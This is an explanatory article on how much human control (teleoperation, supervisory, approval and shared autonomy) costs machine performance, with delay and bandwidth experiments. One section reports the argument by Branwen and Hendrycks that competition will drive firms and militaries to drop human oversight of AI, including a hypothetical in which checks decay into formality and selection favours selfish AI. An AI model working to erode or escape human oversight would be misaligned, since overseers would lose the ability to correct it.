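# The performance cost of keeping humans in control of capable agents

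## Forms of human control and the claim that competition will end them

Human control of a capable machine is any arrangement that lets a person direct what the machine does, approve it, or step in to change it. Undersea robots, self-driving taxis, armed drones, trading programs and AI agents that write software all work under such control at least part of the time. Control takes time and attention, so a machine that waits for a person may do less than it could alone, but the person may also catch mistakes the machine would have made. Engineers have weighed these two effects since the first remote manipulators of the 1940s. The balance now matters to AI safety as well, because several writers argue that as machines improve, human control will hurt performance more than it helps, and companies and armies that keep a person in charge will lose to rivals that do not.

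### Five forms of control

A robot arm might have to move wine glasses from a crate to a shelf without breaking any. Under **direct control**, or teleoperation, a person at a distance watches through a camera, makes all the decisions and commands every movement, using the arm for its reach and strength. Sheridan (1989) describes teleoperation as extending human sensing and manipulation through artificial sensors and actuators.

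**Shared autonomy** continuously combines the person's input with the machine's judgment to produce each action. For example, an operator pushes a joystick roughly toward a glass, and software estimates which glass the operator means, adjusts the path, and loosens the grip. The resulting motion differs from both what the operator commanded and what the software would have done alone.

In **supervisory control**, a person sets goals and limits and sometimes steps in, while the machine carries out the actions. The supervisor might tell the arm to empty the crate, cap the force of its grip, and watch. *Supervisory control* quotes a strict definition from Thomas Sheridan, the engineer most closely associated with the idea, in which people program a computer intermittently and receive information from it continually, while the computer itself closes the control loop. This means the computer senses,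 decides, acts and senses again without waiting for anyone. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) uses a looser definition, in which the supervisor starts, monitors and adjusts processes that otherwise run automatically.

Under **approval control**, the machine must get a person's permission before each action. A robot arm, for example, works out a grip, displays it and waits until the person allows the lift. People often call this having a "human in the loop". A supervisor "on the loop" can interrupt the machine, but it doesn't need their consent to act.

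**Full autonomy** means that the machine chooses and carries out the lifts with no person able or required to intervene in time. Because of the words "in time", the arm still counts as fully autonomous if it has a stop button that nobody could press before the glass hits the floor, or if a manager watches a video of the lifts the next morning.

Real systems mix these forms and switch between them within a single job, but many engineers place them on one scale. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). Ben Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reprints its ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, which is approval control. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then reports, and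 at level 10 it ignores the person. Shared autonomy has no obvious place on the scale, because the levels assign each decision to either the person or the computer.

### Latency, bandwidth and situation awareness

Three quantities determine how much a person slows a machine down or helps it. **Latency** is the delay between an event or command and its effect reaching the other end. If a signal takes half a second each way, the operator sees a glass begin to slip half a second late, and the command to grip harder takes another half second to arrive. The round trip takes one second, not counting the operator's reaction time. Approval control adds delay even over a link with no latency, because the person has to look, judge and answer.

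**Bandwidth** is the rate at which information passes through a link, or through a person's perception, reading and decisions. A narrow link may blur the video too much to show a cracked stem. Even with clear video, someone who needs 15 seconds to judge each proposed grip can approve at most 240 lifts an hour.

**Situation awareness** is an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what comes next. A supervisor who looks up from other work must first find out which glass the arm is holding and why it has stopped. A hasty command at that moment can do more harm than giving no command. Shneiderman reports that critics of autonomy commonly complain that people spend extra effort monitoring a machine whose next move they cannot predict, often with worse results.

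Which of these harms performance most depends on the form of control. Latency affects every movement under direct control. Under supervisory control, it matters mainly when the person intervenes, and whether intervening helps then depends on their situation awareness.

### The cost of control

The **cost of control** is how much worse a system performs under a specified form of human control than when it does the same task alone, counting errors. The cost is negative when the person improves the result.

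Suppose the arm, working alone, takes one minute per glass and breaks one in twenty. Approval adds 15 seconds to each lift, and the person spots most of the bad grips. Count one point for every glass that reaches the shelf and subtract a penalty for every breakage. These invented figures give the following hourly result:

| | Lifts | Intact | Broken | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
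| Arm alone | 60 | 57 | 3 | 54 | 27 |
| Arm under approval control | 48 | 47 | 1 | 46 | 37 |
| Cost of control | | | | 8 | −10 |

With a penalty of *p* points per broken glass, the arm alone scores 57 − 3*p* and the arm under approval scores 47 − *p*. Requiring approval therefore lowers the score by 10 − 2*p* points, which means it lowers the score when *p* is below 5 and raises it when *p* is above 5. Somebody who timed the lifts and ignored the breakages would report a 20 percent loss whatever the value of *p*.

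The choice of baseline matters as much as how errors are counted. Suppose a person using direct control lifts 20 glasses an hour, and the arm lifts 48 under approval control. The second figure is much better, but comparing the two measures what automation adds, not how much the approval step reduces performance. Comparing last year's arm with a supervisor to this year's arm without one is equally misleading, because the newer arm may perform better due to its motors.

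Some machines cannot finish the job alone. An arm that jams after every tenth glass and cannot free itself, for example, would shelve ten glasses and then stand still for the rest of the shift. With a person who clears each jam in a minute, it would shelve about 54 an hour. The performance cost of control would therefore be negative by a large margin, even though the person delays the arm at every jam. A figure for this cost applies only to a particular machine at its present skill, on a particular task and under a specified form of control. It also excludes the supervisor's wages, which an employer will weigh separately.

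### The argument that competition removes people

The claim that competitors will abandon human control rests on four premises:

1. Human control lowers a system's performance.
2. The loss grows as machines improve.
3. Competition rewards performance, and whoever drops control bears little of the added risk.
4. No cheaper form of control is good enough.

If all four hold, those who keep people in charge lose ground until full autonomy becomes normal. The parts of this argument come from writers with different worries, and no single author states it in quite this form.

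Most of the argument about performance comes from Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. It argues against a proposal to make AI safe by confining it to the role of a tool, which answers questions while people review the answers and carry them out. The standard example is Google Maps, which suggests a route but does not drive the car. Branwen cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that as some steps of a process get faster, the remaining steps take up a growing share of the total time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even an infinitely fast program could only double the system's speed.

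The loss grows as the machine gets faster. If the machine takes time *m* over each action and the person takes time *h*, removing the person multiplies the speed by (*m* + *h*)/*m*, or 1 + *h*/*m*. For the arm, with a 60-second lift and a 15-second approval, the factor is 1.25. If the arm becomes ten times as fast, each lift takes 6 seconds but approval still takes 15, so dropping the approval step makes the work 3.5 times as fast. At a hundred times the original speed, the factor is 26. Branwen adds that a gain this large may justify a replacement that is worse than the person in many respects, so long as it is better on cost or speed.

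Branwen extends the point from speed to accuracy with the history of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players left most of the play to the programs and chose among their suggestions, and those choices still contributed a good deal to winning. By about 2007, on Branwen's account, human involvement had begun to worsen results, and players increasingly won by exploiting the opposing human's mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

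Branwen's essay also argues that a system that can act can learn by choosing which data to collect and testing its own ideas. The Go program AlphaGo first learned by predicting the moves in human games, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Branwen also offers a short proof that an agent can never do worse than a tool, because an agent can always decline to act and so can do everything the tool does and sometimes more. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is a mistake. It also compares one machine with another, so it does not cover a supervisor who knows something that neither machine knows.

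None of this would remove anyone from control unless organizations had a reason to act on it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gives the fullest account of that reason in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). The paper argues that natural selection applies to anything that varies, passes on its traits and spreads at different rates depending on those traits, and that AI systems meet all three conditions. In a scenario it labels hypothetical, people begin by checking AI outputs carefully. After months or years without a correction, companies drop the checks to be more efficient. They then give the AIs vaguer goals, along with bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that hold back lose to competitors that do not.

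Hendrycks bases the part about risk on an analogy with pollution, where intense competition can produce very successful companies that harm people who have no say. He grants that safety has some commercial value but holds that the desire for performance outweighs it. He spends much of the paper arguing that selection will favor AI systems that behave selfishly. The claim about oversight does not need that conclusion, since even a perfectly docile machine would be faster if it didn't have to wait for a person. Hendrycks does not treat the outcome as certain, because coordination on an unprecedented scale could restrain the competition.

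The argument is sharpest when applied to war. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre (2021) cites Robert Work, who asked while US deputy secretary of defense how the United States should respond if its rivals field machines that make faster decisions, even if those decisions are bad. Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, calls this a security dilemma. One side automates to protect itself, the other feels less safe and automates in turn, and both may end with less control and no relative gain. Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) raised the worry earlier and described a "battlefield singularity", a term from Chinese military academics for the point at which combat outpaces human decisions. Regulators can halt trading on stock exchanges when prices move too fast, but Scharre notes that states have no higher authority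 to stop them in the same way.

Scharre is more cautious about the conclusion than readers who quote Work's question tend to be. The 2021 article argues that, given the limits of AI at the time, people and machines would make the best decisions together, with speed as the machine's advantage. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025, Scharre expected strong pressure to remove people "at least in certain kinds of scenarios", and said that what works on the battlefield would ultimately decide the matter. In Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre observes that the existing weapons that fire without waiting for a person are defensive, and that a supervisor can still stop them.

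The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, accepts that "machine speed" is attractive but doubts that militaries will adopt it everywhere, because they want their systems to work and like to keep full control of their weapons, especially those capable of mass destruction. Horowitz also distinguishes how effective a technology is from how effective people believe it to be. People are typically overconfident in a technology early on, and may later distrust it even after it has become reliable. This complicates the premise about rewards, since a commander or chief executive will decide whether to drop human control based on how well they believe a system performs, which may be well above or below its actual performance.

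The argument fails without the last premise, because an operator who finds approval control too slow could otherwise move to supervisory control and recover most of the speed without full autonomy. Branwen argues that light oversight decays. People who mostly accept a machine's choices lose the skill to judge them, like drivers following GPS directions, until their interventions introduce more errors than they fix. They also check the system less as they trust it more. Branwen sees signs of the same decay in the US drone program, where too few pilots and too much work were turning human control into a formality. The essay concedes that law and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the shift to autonomy in some fields, but Branwen expects the pressure to remain.

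### The case for high control and high automation

Sheridan's work on supervisory control suggests otherwise, because this form of control takes the person out of the fast inner loop without taking away their authority. In Branwen's own example, suppose the supervisor of the faster arm, which needs 6 seconds per glass, spends 30 seconds setting limits for each crate of 60 glasses. The human time per glass falls from 15 seconds to half a second. Removing the person would then speed up the work by about 8 percent, whereas under approval control it would have made the work 3.5 times as fast. If the arm becomes faster still, removing the person would again bring a larger speedup, unless each instruction can cover a larger job. The supervisor also no longer sees every grip before it happens, so the limits have to prevent the breakages that individual approval would have caught.

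Shneiderman turns this possibility into a general program called human-centered AI. Its central idea is that automation and human control are separate axes, so a design can score high on both. Shneiderman blames the ten-level scale that Sheridan helped write for the belief that every gain in automation must reduce human control, and quotes Sheridan's later remark that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

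Most of the evidence in Shneiderman's paper comes from familiar devices. A phone camera sets focus and exposure and corrects for a shaking hand, while the user frames the picture and can tap to move the focus. An elevator runs its own doors, motors and safety brakes, and the passenger chooses the floor. The most detailed example is a pump that delivers pain medication after surgery. A plain drip gives a fixed dose, with little automation and little control. A more automated pump could choose doses using body sensors, but sensors do not measure how much pain the patient feels. A pump with a trigger lets the patient decide when to take a dose, and needs a lockout, typically of 6 to 10 minutes, to prevent an overdose. Shneiderman's preferred design keeps the trigger, lets software adjust the dose to the patient and the disease, and has a hospital control center monitor hundreds of pumps. On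 this account, human control improves the result because the patient supplies information that the machine lacks.

These examples illustrate good design but do not measure performance with and without the person, and Shneiderman does not claim that the combination always works. Airbags, pacemakers and defensive weapons have to act before anyone could intervene, so for them the paper relies on careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. It warns against both too much automation and too much human control. Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic system that the manual did not describe and that pilots were not trained to override. Too much human control, on the other hand, allows people to make deadly mistakes that a simple interlock would prevent. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates the framework and keeps both warnings.

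Other writers in the same tradition let the form of control vary with the stakes. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, would give AI full autonomy over low-risk routine work, require supervision for moderate risks such as content moderation, and reserve the final decision for people in high-risk uses such as surgical robots and weapons. They also require the person to understand the system, be able to change its behavior, and answer for the outcome. By that test, the overseers in Branwen's account, who approve whatever the machine proposes, have already lost control, even though the machine still waits for their approval.

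Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as control. Elevator passengers approve none of the motor's actions and still feel in charge, because they only care about choosing the floor and people have come to trust elevators over a century of use. Whether a commander could direct a drone swarm in the same way, or a manager a team of software agents, depends on how well a few instructions given in advance can replace judgment at the moment of action. Shneiderman lists objective measures of control and autonomy as future work.

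## Remote manipulators with a time delay

When a person controls a machine directly, anything lost between them affects the result. Engineers have measured this loss for decades on remote manipulators, mechanical arms that follow commands from an operator behind a radiation shield or, in space agencies' plans, on another world. Most of the arms in these experiments could do nothing alone, so human control improved their performance. The measurements are still useful because they show how much of their skill people keep when they work through a machine, and an autonomous arm only has to beat that reduced level to outperform a human operator.

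### The loss without any delay

A person working through a remotely controlled arm in the next room, with no noticeable delay, is several times slower than the same person using bare hands. *Performance Evaluation of a 6 Axis High Fidelity Generalized Force Reflecting Teleoperator*, by Hannaford and Wood, describes tests at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in which five operators swapped Velcro-backed blocks, pushed a peg into tight holes and plugged in electrical connectors. The operators were students with two to four hours of practice, and they saw the task only through three television cameras. They did the tasks by hand, through the arm without force feedback, and through the arm with force feedback, in which motors push back on the operator's hand when the arm meets resistance.

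| | Average time | Errors per attempt | Force exerted (squared and summed, lb²·s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote arm | 92 s | 3.0 | about 3,500 |
| Remote arm with force feedback | 63 s | 1.1 | about 500 |
| Bare hands | 14 s | 0 | about 200 |

Operators took 6.6 times as long with the arm as with their bare hands, or 4.5 times as long when the arm had force feedback. Both ratios are probably too low, because the averages omit a fourth task, locking a bayonet connector, which operators often failed to finish.

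The loss of touch explains part of the gap. Hannaford and Wood timed each phase of the peg task and found that carrying the peg through the air took 32 seconds with or without force feedback. But force feedback cut insertion from 31 seconds to 11 and extraction from 35 to 10. Operators who can feel the peg catch on the rim know which way to shift it, instead of having to guess from sight and push. The Velcro task took longer with force feedback, 83 seconds instead of 72, though operators pressed less hard.

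Most of the gap remained even with force feedback. Hill and Salisbury (1977), in *Study to Design and Develop Remote Manipulator Systems*, point out that a remote arm leaves the operator with six degrees of freedom, three of movement and three of rotation. The operator loses the hand's dexterity and sense of touch. For example, a gripper cannot roll a peg between its fingertips to straighten it.

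Television also takes away depth. Black's (1970) MIT master's thesis, *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, describes operators who lowered a peg thinking it was over the hole when it was in front of or behind it. They learned to judge distance from shadows, and then by jiggling the peg around the target until it looked right, which works only if the picture shows each movement promptly.

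### Move-and-wait

A signal takes about 2.5 seconds to travel to the Moon and back. *Exploratory study on time-delayed excavator teleoperation in virtual lunar construction simulation*, by Seo, Gupta and Ham, puts the delay in practice at nearer 3 seconds, because processing and relays add time. In 1963, Sheridan and William Ferrell, his doctoral student at MIT, published the first experiment on the effect of such delays. Their arm moved in two directions and could close its fingers. Operators watched the arm as they used it to grasp a small block, with round-trip delays of 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds.

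If an operator with a 3-second delay steers as people normally do, by watching and correcting, they push the control toward the block, see nothing happen, and keep pushing. By the time the picture shows the fingers at the block, another three seconds of commands have been sent or carried out, and the arm overshoots. The operator pulls back, again sees no response, and pulls too far. Because the operator bases each correction on an outdated picture, the errors can grow.

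Ferrell studied the delay problem in his doctoral thesis, *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1964), and reported in a 1965 follow-up paper that most operators spontaneously adopted a strategy he called move-and-wait. The operator judges the distance to the block, makes one movement without relying on the picture, and then holds still for a full round trip, until the picture shows where the arm came to rest. The operator then judges the remaining distance and makes another, usually smaller, movement. After the last movement, the operator closes the arm's fingers and waits once more to see whether they have gripped the block.

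This habit makes the loss predictable. If every pause costs one reaction time plus one round trip, then approximately

T = T₀ + N × (r + d)

where T₀ is the time the task takes without delay, N the number of moves that end in a pause, r the operator's reaction time and d the round-trip delay. The final pause to confirm the grip counts toward N if the operator makes one. Ferrell's useful discovery was that N depends on the difficulty of the task, so he could predict completion times under delay from data he had collected without any.

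Suppose a task takes 5 seconds without a delay and requires 4 moves, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a delay of 3 seconds. The predicted time is 5 + 4 × 3.2 = 17.8 seconds, about 3.6 times as long. The operator pauses for 12.8 of those seconds. An arm that did the undelayed task in half the time would still need 15.3 seconds with the delay, so the slowdown relative to the undelayed arm would rise from 3.6 times to 6.1 times, as Branwen's argument from Amdahl's law would suggest.

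Ferrell's arm was rudimentary. In a thesis, Black tested whether the rule held for a full arm with six degrees of freedom. To create the delay, Black threaded one videotape through two recorders, recording on the first and playing back on the second. With the heads 26.25 inches apart and the tape running at 7.5 inches a second, the picture arrived 3.5 seconds late. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg. They did each task at an easy and a hard scale, for 360 trials in all.

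All the operators adopted move-and-wait without being told about it. Completion time rose linearly with the number of pauses, as Ferrell had found. But the tasks took roughly ten times as long with the delay as without it, a far larger increase than in the worked example. According to the formula, the difference comes from extra pauses. A 5-second task would take 50 seconds at this delay if the operator paused about 12 times, instead of the 4 in the example. If anything, the tenfold figure understates the slowdown, because Black stopped and repeated any trial in which the operator made a serious error, so the averages include only successful trials.

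Delay also undermines force feedback, which would otherwise let the operator feel what the arm touches. If the arm hits a table, the force reaches the operator's hand seconds later, when they may already have changed course. It then moves the control and sends the arm an unintended command. Ferrell showed that this can make the system unstable, and Black ran the experiment with force feedback switched off. Without it, the students sometimes pressed the arm so hard against the table that it could not slide, and wasted several rounds of moving and waiting before they noticed.

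*A Rate-Controlled Teleoperator Task With Simulated Transport Delays* (Pennington, 1983) also found that completion time rose linearly with delay, using a different kind of control. Four people at NASA's Langley Research Center used a joystick and switches to guide a simulated arm, aligning a probe with six holes in turn. Their average time in seconds was 137 + 145*d*, where *d* is the delay in seconds. At a 2-second delay the task took 427 seconds, about three times as long as with no delay. If each pause lasted one round trip, a slope of 145 means about 145 pauses per run, or 24 per hole.

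### How much delay is too much

Published limits on tolerable delay range from about a quarter of a second to 2 seconds. The limits vary partly because experimenters define failure differently, but mostly because only some operators have time to wait.

Pennington's operators began alternating between moving and waiting at the shortest delay tested, 0.25 seconds, so by one standard the delay had already disrupted normal control. Yet their alignment was as accurate at 2 seconds as at zero. Pennington had told them that accuracy mattered more than time, and the simulated arm stayed where they left it. For a task like this, there is no threshold within the range tested at which accuracy drops, but the task takes longer as the delay grows.

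In a 2014 experiment by the University of Cincinnati and SRI International, people guided a robot arm along a set path under added delays of up to 2.5 seconds (Korte, Nair and colleagues, *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*). Beyond 1.5 seconds, the operators began to move and pause, which took longer but kept them on the path. The experimenters then removed the option of waiting by setting a 90-second limit and using signals to pace the operators from one gate to the next. Under these conditions, tracking error kept rising past 1.5 seconds, and some people could not finish. Korte and colleagues put the threshold at 1.5 to 2.0 seconds. The video link added another quarter to half a second, so the true delay was longer.

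Delay is harder to tolerate in a car than in a robot arm because the car keeps moving before the driver sees where it is. At 50 kilometers an hour, it covers about 4 meters in 300 milliseconds and more than 12 meters in 900. *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System* (Lim, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 licensed drivers in a simulator, where they changed lanes twice between rows of cones. Each driver made five runs at each of seven delays between 0 and 900 milliseconds. A 60-second limit kept drivers from creeping through the course, the driving equivalent of move-and-wait.

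Driving was stable with delays of up to about 300 milliseconds, then worsened gradually. The average deviation from the center of the track, on the experimenters' scale, was 0.27 with no delay, 0.26 at 300 milliseconds, 0.43 at 500 and 0.99 at 900. The increase over no delay was statistically reliable only from 500 milliseconds, though Lim and colleagues report that drivers hit significantly more cones above 300.

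At the longer delays, the drivers also went faster and finished sooner. Lim and colleagues interpret this as drivers putting arrival ahead of safety. Measuring only completion time would have made longer delays appear to improve remote driving.

Being allowed to stop does not always let operators overcome a delay. In *Effects of Onset Latency and Robot Speed Delays on Mimicry-Control Teleoperation*, Rakita, Mutlu and Gleicher (2020) tested 21 volunteers with a robot arm that copied the movements of the operator's own arm. The volunteers had a minute to put two foam blocks into a bin. When the total delay was 500 milliseconds or more, none of them managed it, even though they began to move in a start-and-stop pattern.

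The time limit is part of the reason, and the type of control may be another. Operators can let go of Pennington's joystick and rest while the picture catches up, but when the control is their own arm, they have to hold it still in midair. Black's students had the same trouble with a control that followed the hand. Even their breathing moved it during the 3.5-second waits, and Black recommended adding a brake.

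Rakita and colleagues also tested slowness separately from delay. In some trials the robot responded at once but moved more slowly than the person, with speed limits set so that it lagged about as far behind as in the delayed trials. Performance did not collapse. People made larger movements to pull the robot along, and they traced letters slightly more accurately the slower it went. Delay makes a robot much harder to control than slowness does, so a designer who has to choose between them should accept a slower robot.

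### Bandwidth and the ten bits per second

Delay limits how often an operator can correct an arm. A separate limit is how much the operator can specify with each movement. The standard description is Fitts's law, which the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1954. The time to move a hand to a target is

movement time = a + b × log₂(2D/W)

where D is the distance to the target, W is its width, and a and b are constants fitted to the person and the device. The logarithm is called the index of difficulty, and its unit is the bit. A movement of 16 centimeters to a target 2 centimeters wide has a difficulty of 4 bits, and halving the width makes it 5. Fitts's volunteers, tapping between metal plates, managed roughly 10 bits a second, so the extra bit cost them about a tenth of a second.

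Under delay, each added bit of difficulty takes far more time. Ferrell used a close relative of this index, the logarithm of distance over tolerance, and found that the number of pauses rises in proportion to it, so extra precision requires extra round trips. In Black's plate task, operators had to position a plate so that its hole fit around a half-inch peg. Narrowing the hole from 1 inch to five-eighths made no reliable difference to positioning time when the picture was live, but with the 3.5-second delay the narrow hole took significantly longer.

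*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2025) extends Fitts's figure to human behavior in general, estimating that people act at about 10 bits a second. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second, and each character carries only about 1 bit of new information because English is so predictable. The paper arrives at similar rates for skilled video-game players and people who memorize numbers in competitions. By contrast, the senses take in roughly one billion bits a second.

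Taken literally, the estimate implies that direct control is slow. Setting a gripper's position and angle means choosing six numbers. If each must be accurate to one part in 32, it requires 5 bits, so a single pose requires 30 bits, or 3 seconds of a person's full capacity. A machine could read and set the same six numbers hundreds of times a second.

There are good reasons not to take the 10-bit estimate so literally. It counts the choices a person makes among a task's options but leaves out most of what the nervous system does to carry them out, such as the constant small adjustments that keep an arm steady. Black's students moved the arm in several directions at once rather than setting six numbers one after another, and Black thought it would have been hard to train them to do otherwise. Unlike a keyboard, a control that follows the hand uses this coordination, which the estimate does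 not count.

Bits also measure how much a message narrows the possibilities, not how much it is worth. For example, an operator can stop an arm from crushing a hose by sending a single bit.

If the arm can work out the pose itself, a person only has to choose which of eight glasses it should pick up. That choice takes 3 bits, a tenth of what specifying the full pose takes. Low human bandwidth is therefore a stronger argument against having people steer the arm than against having them decide what it should do.

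### The operator or the network

On Earth, signals travel fast enough that networks need not impose long delays. In *Teleoperation Bottlenecks* (2026), Varga and Haidegger argue that the network is largely no longer the reason remote operation is still rare after six decades of research. They write that 5G mobile networks, under favorable conditions, already meet the needs of most applications. Their tables show that remote surgery tolerates delays of up to 300 milliseconds and care robots up to 500, while 5G delays are 10 to 50. They attribute the remaining limits on performance to the operator's situation awareness, mental workload and training, and to the design of the interface.

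Varga and Haidegger's own experiment adds little support for the claim that operators matter more than delay. Five people used a surgical robot to guide a loop along a bent wire, over a connection with a round trip of less than 20 milliseconds. Performance varied strongly with experience, and force feedback appeared to help experienced operators while burdening novices. But Varga and Haidegger did not measure workload, and they describe the results as qualitative observations. They also kept the network good throughout and never varied the delay, so their results cannot show whether delay matters less than the operator.

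The older experiments provide stronger evidence for improving the interface. Hannaford and Wood's operators were 4.5 to 6.6 times slower than bare hands, even without a network. Pennington compared two ways of controlling the simulated arm. Operators either turned each joint separately or chose the direction the tip should move and let a computer work out the joint movements. Steering the joints took about 460 seconds with no delay, while steering the tip took about 427 seconds with a 2-second delay. For that task, a better interface saved more time than removing the entire delay to a satellite and back would have.

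Still, the tables in *Teleoperation Bottlenecks* do not fully support its conclusion. According to them, the force-feedback loop in surgery must take less than 10 milliseconds, and commands must reach a remotely driven car in less than 20. A network that takes 10 to 50 milliseconds will often exceed both limits. The tables also list "tail latency", meaning occasional very late signals, among the main obstacles to remote driving. A driver in traffic is hurt by the longest delay of the trip rather than the average.

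Varga and Haidegger also suggest that cutting latency below about 40 milliseconds brings no direct perceptual benefit in many tasks, because that is the lower bound of human visual reaction time. This reason is weak because delay adds to reaction time, as the *r* + *d* in Ferrell's formula shows.

The claim is most convincing for work that a person can do at their own pace over a good terrestrial network. It does not cover the Moon, where a better network cannot shorten the signal's travel time, or other planets, where the delay is longer.

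### What predictive displays recover

When engineers cannot shorten the delay, they can try to hide it with a predictive display. The display calculates what the arm will probably do in response to each command and immediately shows the operator the result. It might draw a simulated arm over the delayed video. The operator steers the simulated arm, and the real arm repeats the movement a second or two later.

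Ferrell's formula gives a rough estimate of the gain. Suppose a perfect ghost removed the first three pauses from the 5-second task and left only the last, when the operator has to see whether the fingers really hold the block. The task would take 5 + 3.2 = 8.2 seconds instead of 17.8, recovering three-quarters of the time lost to delay.

Real predictive displays recover less of the time lost to delay when their model is wrong. If the predicted image of the arm is half a centimeter from where the arm will be, the operator can still cross open space without stopping, but has to go back to moving and waiting for the final alignment. Black found that under delay, precise positioning took a larger share of the total time and carrying the object took a smaller one. A crude predictor therefore helps most with crossing open space, which is the part of the task that delay slows least.

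Even a simple cue can be useful. Pennington's screen showed a small arrow as soon as the computer received a command, long before the arm appeared to move. The operators said it helped most at the longer delays, because they knew a response was coming. When a wire broke behind one of the switches, the missing arrow revealed the fault. However, Pennington left the arrow on in every trial, so the experiment could not measure how much time it saved.

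Lim and colleagues describe recent remote driving systems that use machine learning or geometry to predict the camera image. These systems correct what the driver sees, but the steering command still reaches the car late, a problem they call critical and still challenging. A predictor can calculate where the car will be in half a second from its speed and the position of the wheel, but it can't show a pedestrian who stepped off the curb after the last image was sent.

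The operator also learns of a slipping block or a jammed peg half a round trip late, and the response takes another half to arrive, however good the ghost is. To react sooner, a device at the far end has to sense the slip and tighten the grip without waiting for the operator. Researchers at MIT took up that idea very soon after they measured the delay. In *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, McCandlish (1966) gave part of the work to a computer and found some advantages on tasks that were hard to control directly.

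## Robot arms and brain interfaces under shared control

In shared autonomy, a computer takes over part of a manipulation task and usually has to infer the operator's goal from their movements. Much of the research on shared autonomy aims to help people with paralysis, who may have to steer a robot arm with an adapted joystick or a brain signal. A joystick controls only two or three of the arm's six degrees of freedom at once.

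### Inferring the goal and blending the commands

Suppose a robot arm faces two glasses, one straight ahead and the other ahead and to the right. The software starts by giving each glass a 50 percent chance of being the one the user wants. Its model of how people use the joystick treats direct pushes toward the wanted glass as likely and roundabout ones as unlikely. After each push, the software updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule. If a forward push is three times as likely from a user who wants the glass straight ahead as from one who wants the other glass, the probability of the glass straight ahead rises from 50 to 75 percent. A second such push raises it to 90 percent.

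The software then combines the person's command with its own. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) gave many earlier systems a common form, usually written as

action = (1 − a) × human input + a × machine action

The weight *a* runs from 0 (direct control) to 1 (the machine does the steering). It normally rises with the software's confidence in the inferred goal. With two possible goals, a simple measure of confidence is the difference between their probabilities, which is 0.8 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

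Suppose the person does want the glass ahead, and the arm's top speed is 10 centimeters a second. The person's hand wobbles, so the joystick commands 9 centimeters a second forward and 3 to the right, while the machine commands 10 forward. With *a* at 0.8, the arm moves 9.8 forward and 0.6 to the right, so blending removes four-fifths of the sideways error.

Now suppose the person's first two pushes drifted to the right, and the software assigns a 90 percent probability to the wrong glass. Its command is 8 centimeters a second to the right and 6 forward. When the person pushes straight ahead at full speed, the arm moves 6.4 to the right and 6.8 forward. Even when the person pushes fully to the left, the arm still moves right at 4.4. The person regains control only when the software changes its estimate. If a push to the left is six times as likely from someone who wants the glass ahead as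 from someone who wants the wrong glass, that push lowers the probability of the wrong glass to 60 percent and *a* to 0.2. The same push then moves the arm left at 6.4 centimeters a second.

That recovery depends on the right glass being on the software's list of goals. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues point out in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* that a robot whose list lacks the person's real goal will hinder them by helping with something else. Their robot returns control to the person if no goal on its list explains the person's input. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded from a user study that the weight should also depend on how reliable the robot and the particular user are.

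### Two alternatives to blending

Blending offers no help while the odds are even, although both glasses lie ahead and the arm could safely start forward. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, developed a method that acts before it knows the goal. For each possible move, the software works out what the rest of the task would cost if the person wanted the first glass, and again if they wanted the second. It then weights these costs by the current odds:

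expected cost of a move = sum over goals of (probability of the goal × cost of the move given that goal)

The arm makes the move with the lowest expected cost, which includes a penalty for departing from the person's command. The "hindsight" is a simplifying assumption that the goal will become known right after the move, which makes the calculation fast enough to run while the person steers. In the example, the arm would advance at once and put off most of the turn until the odds changed. Javdani and colleagues did not use the arm's own motion as evidence of the person's goal, because counting its progress toward a glass would reinforce the software's first estimate, whether or not it was right.

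One study compared hindsight optimization with blending in ten people who had worked with robots but had not used the system. Each person picked up a canteen, a block and a cup with each method. They finished faster and used the joystick less with hindsight optimization, but leaned toward blending when asked which they preferred. The average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimization), which was not statistically reliable with ten people. Some participants learned to let the arm do most of the work and nudged it toward the right object, while those who preferred blending often pushed against the assistance. One complained that the arm seemed to have a mind of its own. Both methods included assistance, so the study shows which was faster but not how much performance is lost by keeping a person involved.

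Both methods need a list of goals and a model of how people pursue them. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) built a copilot that uses neither. It is a neural network that learns by trial and error to estimate the value of each available action from the vehicle's state and the keys the person is pressing. Its reward combines fixed penalties, such as those for speed and tilt, with a signal at the end for success or failure. The copilot discards actions whose estimated value is too far below that of the best action, then carries out the remaining action closest to the person's command. It therefore leaves the command unchanged if its estimated value is high enough, whereas blending alters the command whenever the machine's command differs and *a* is above zero.

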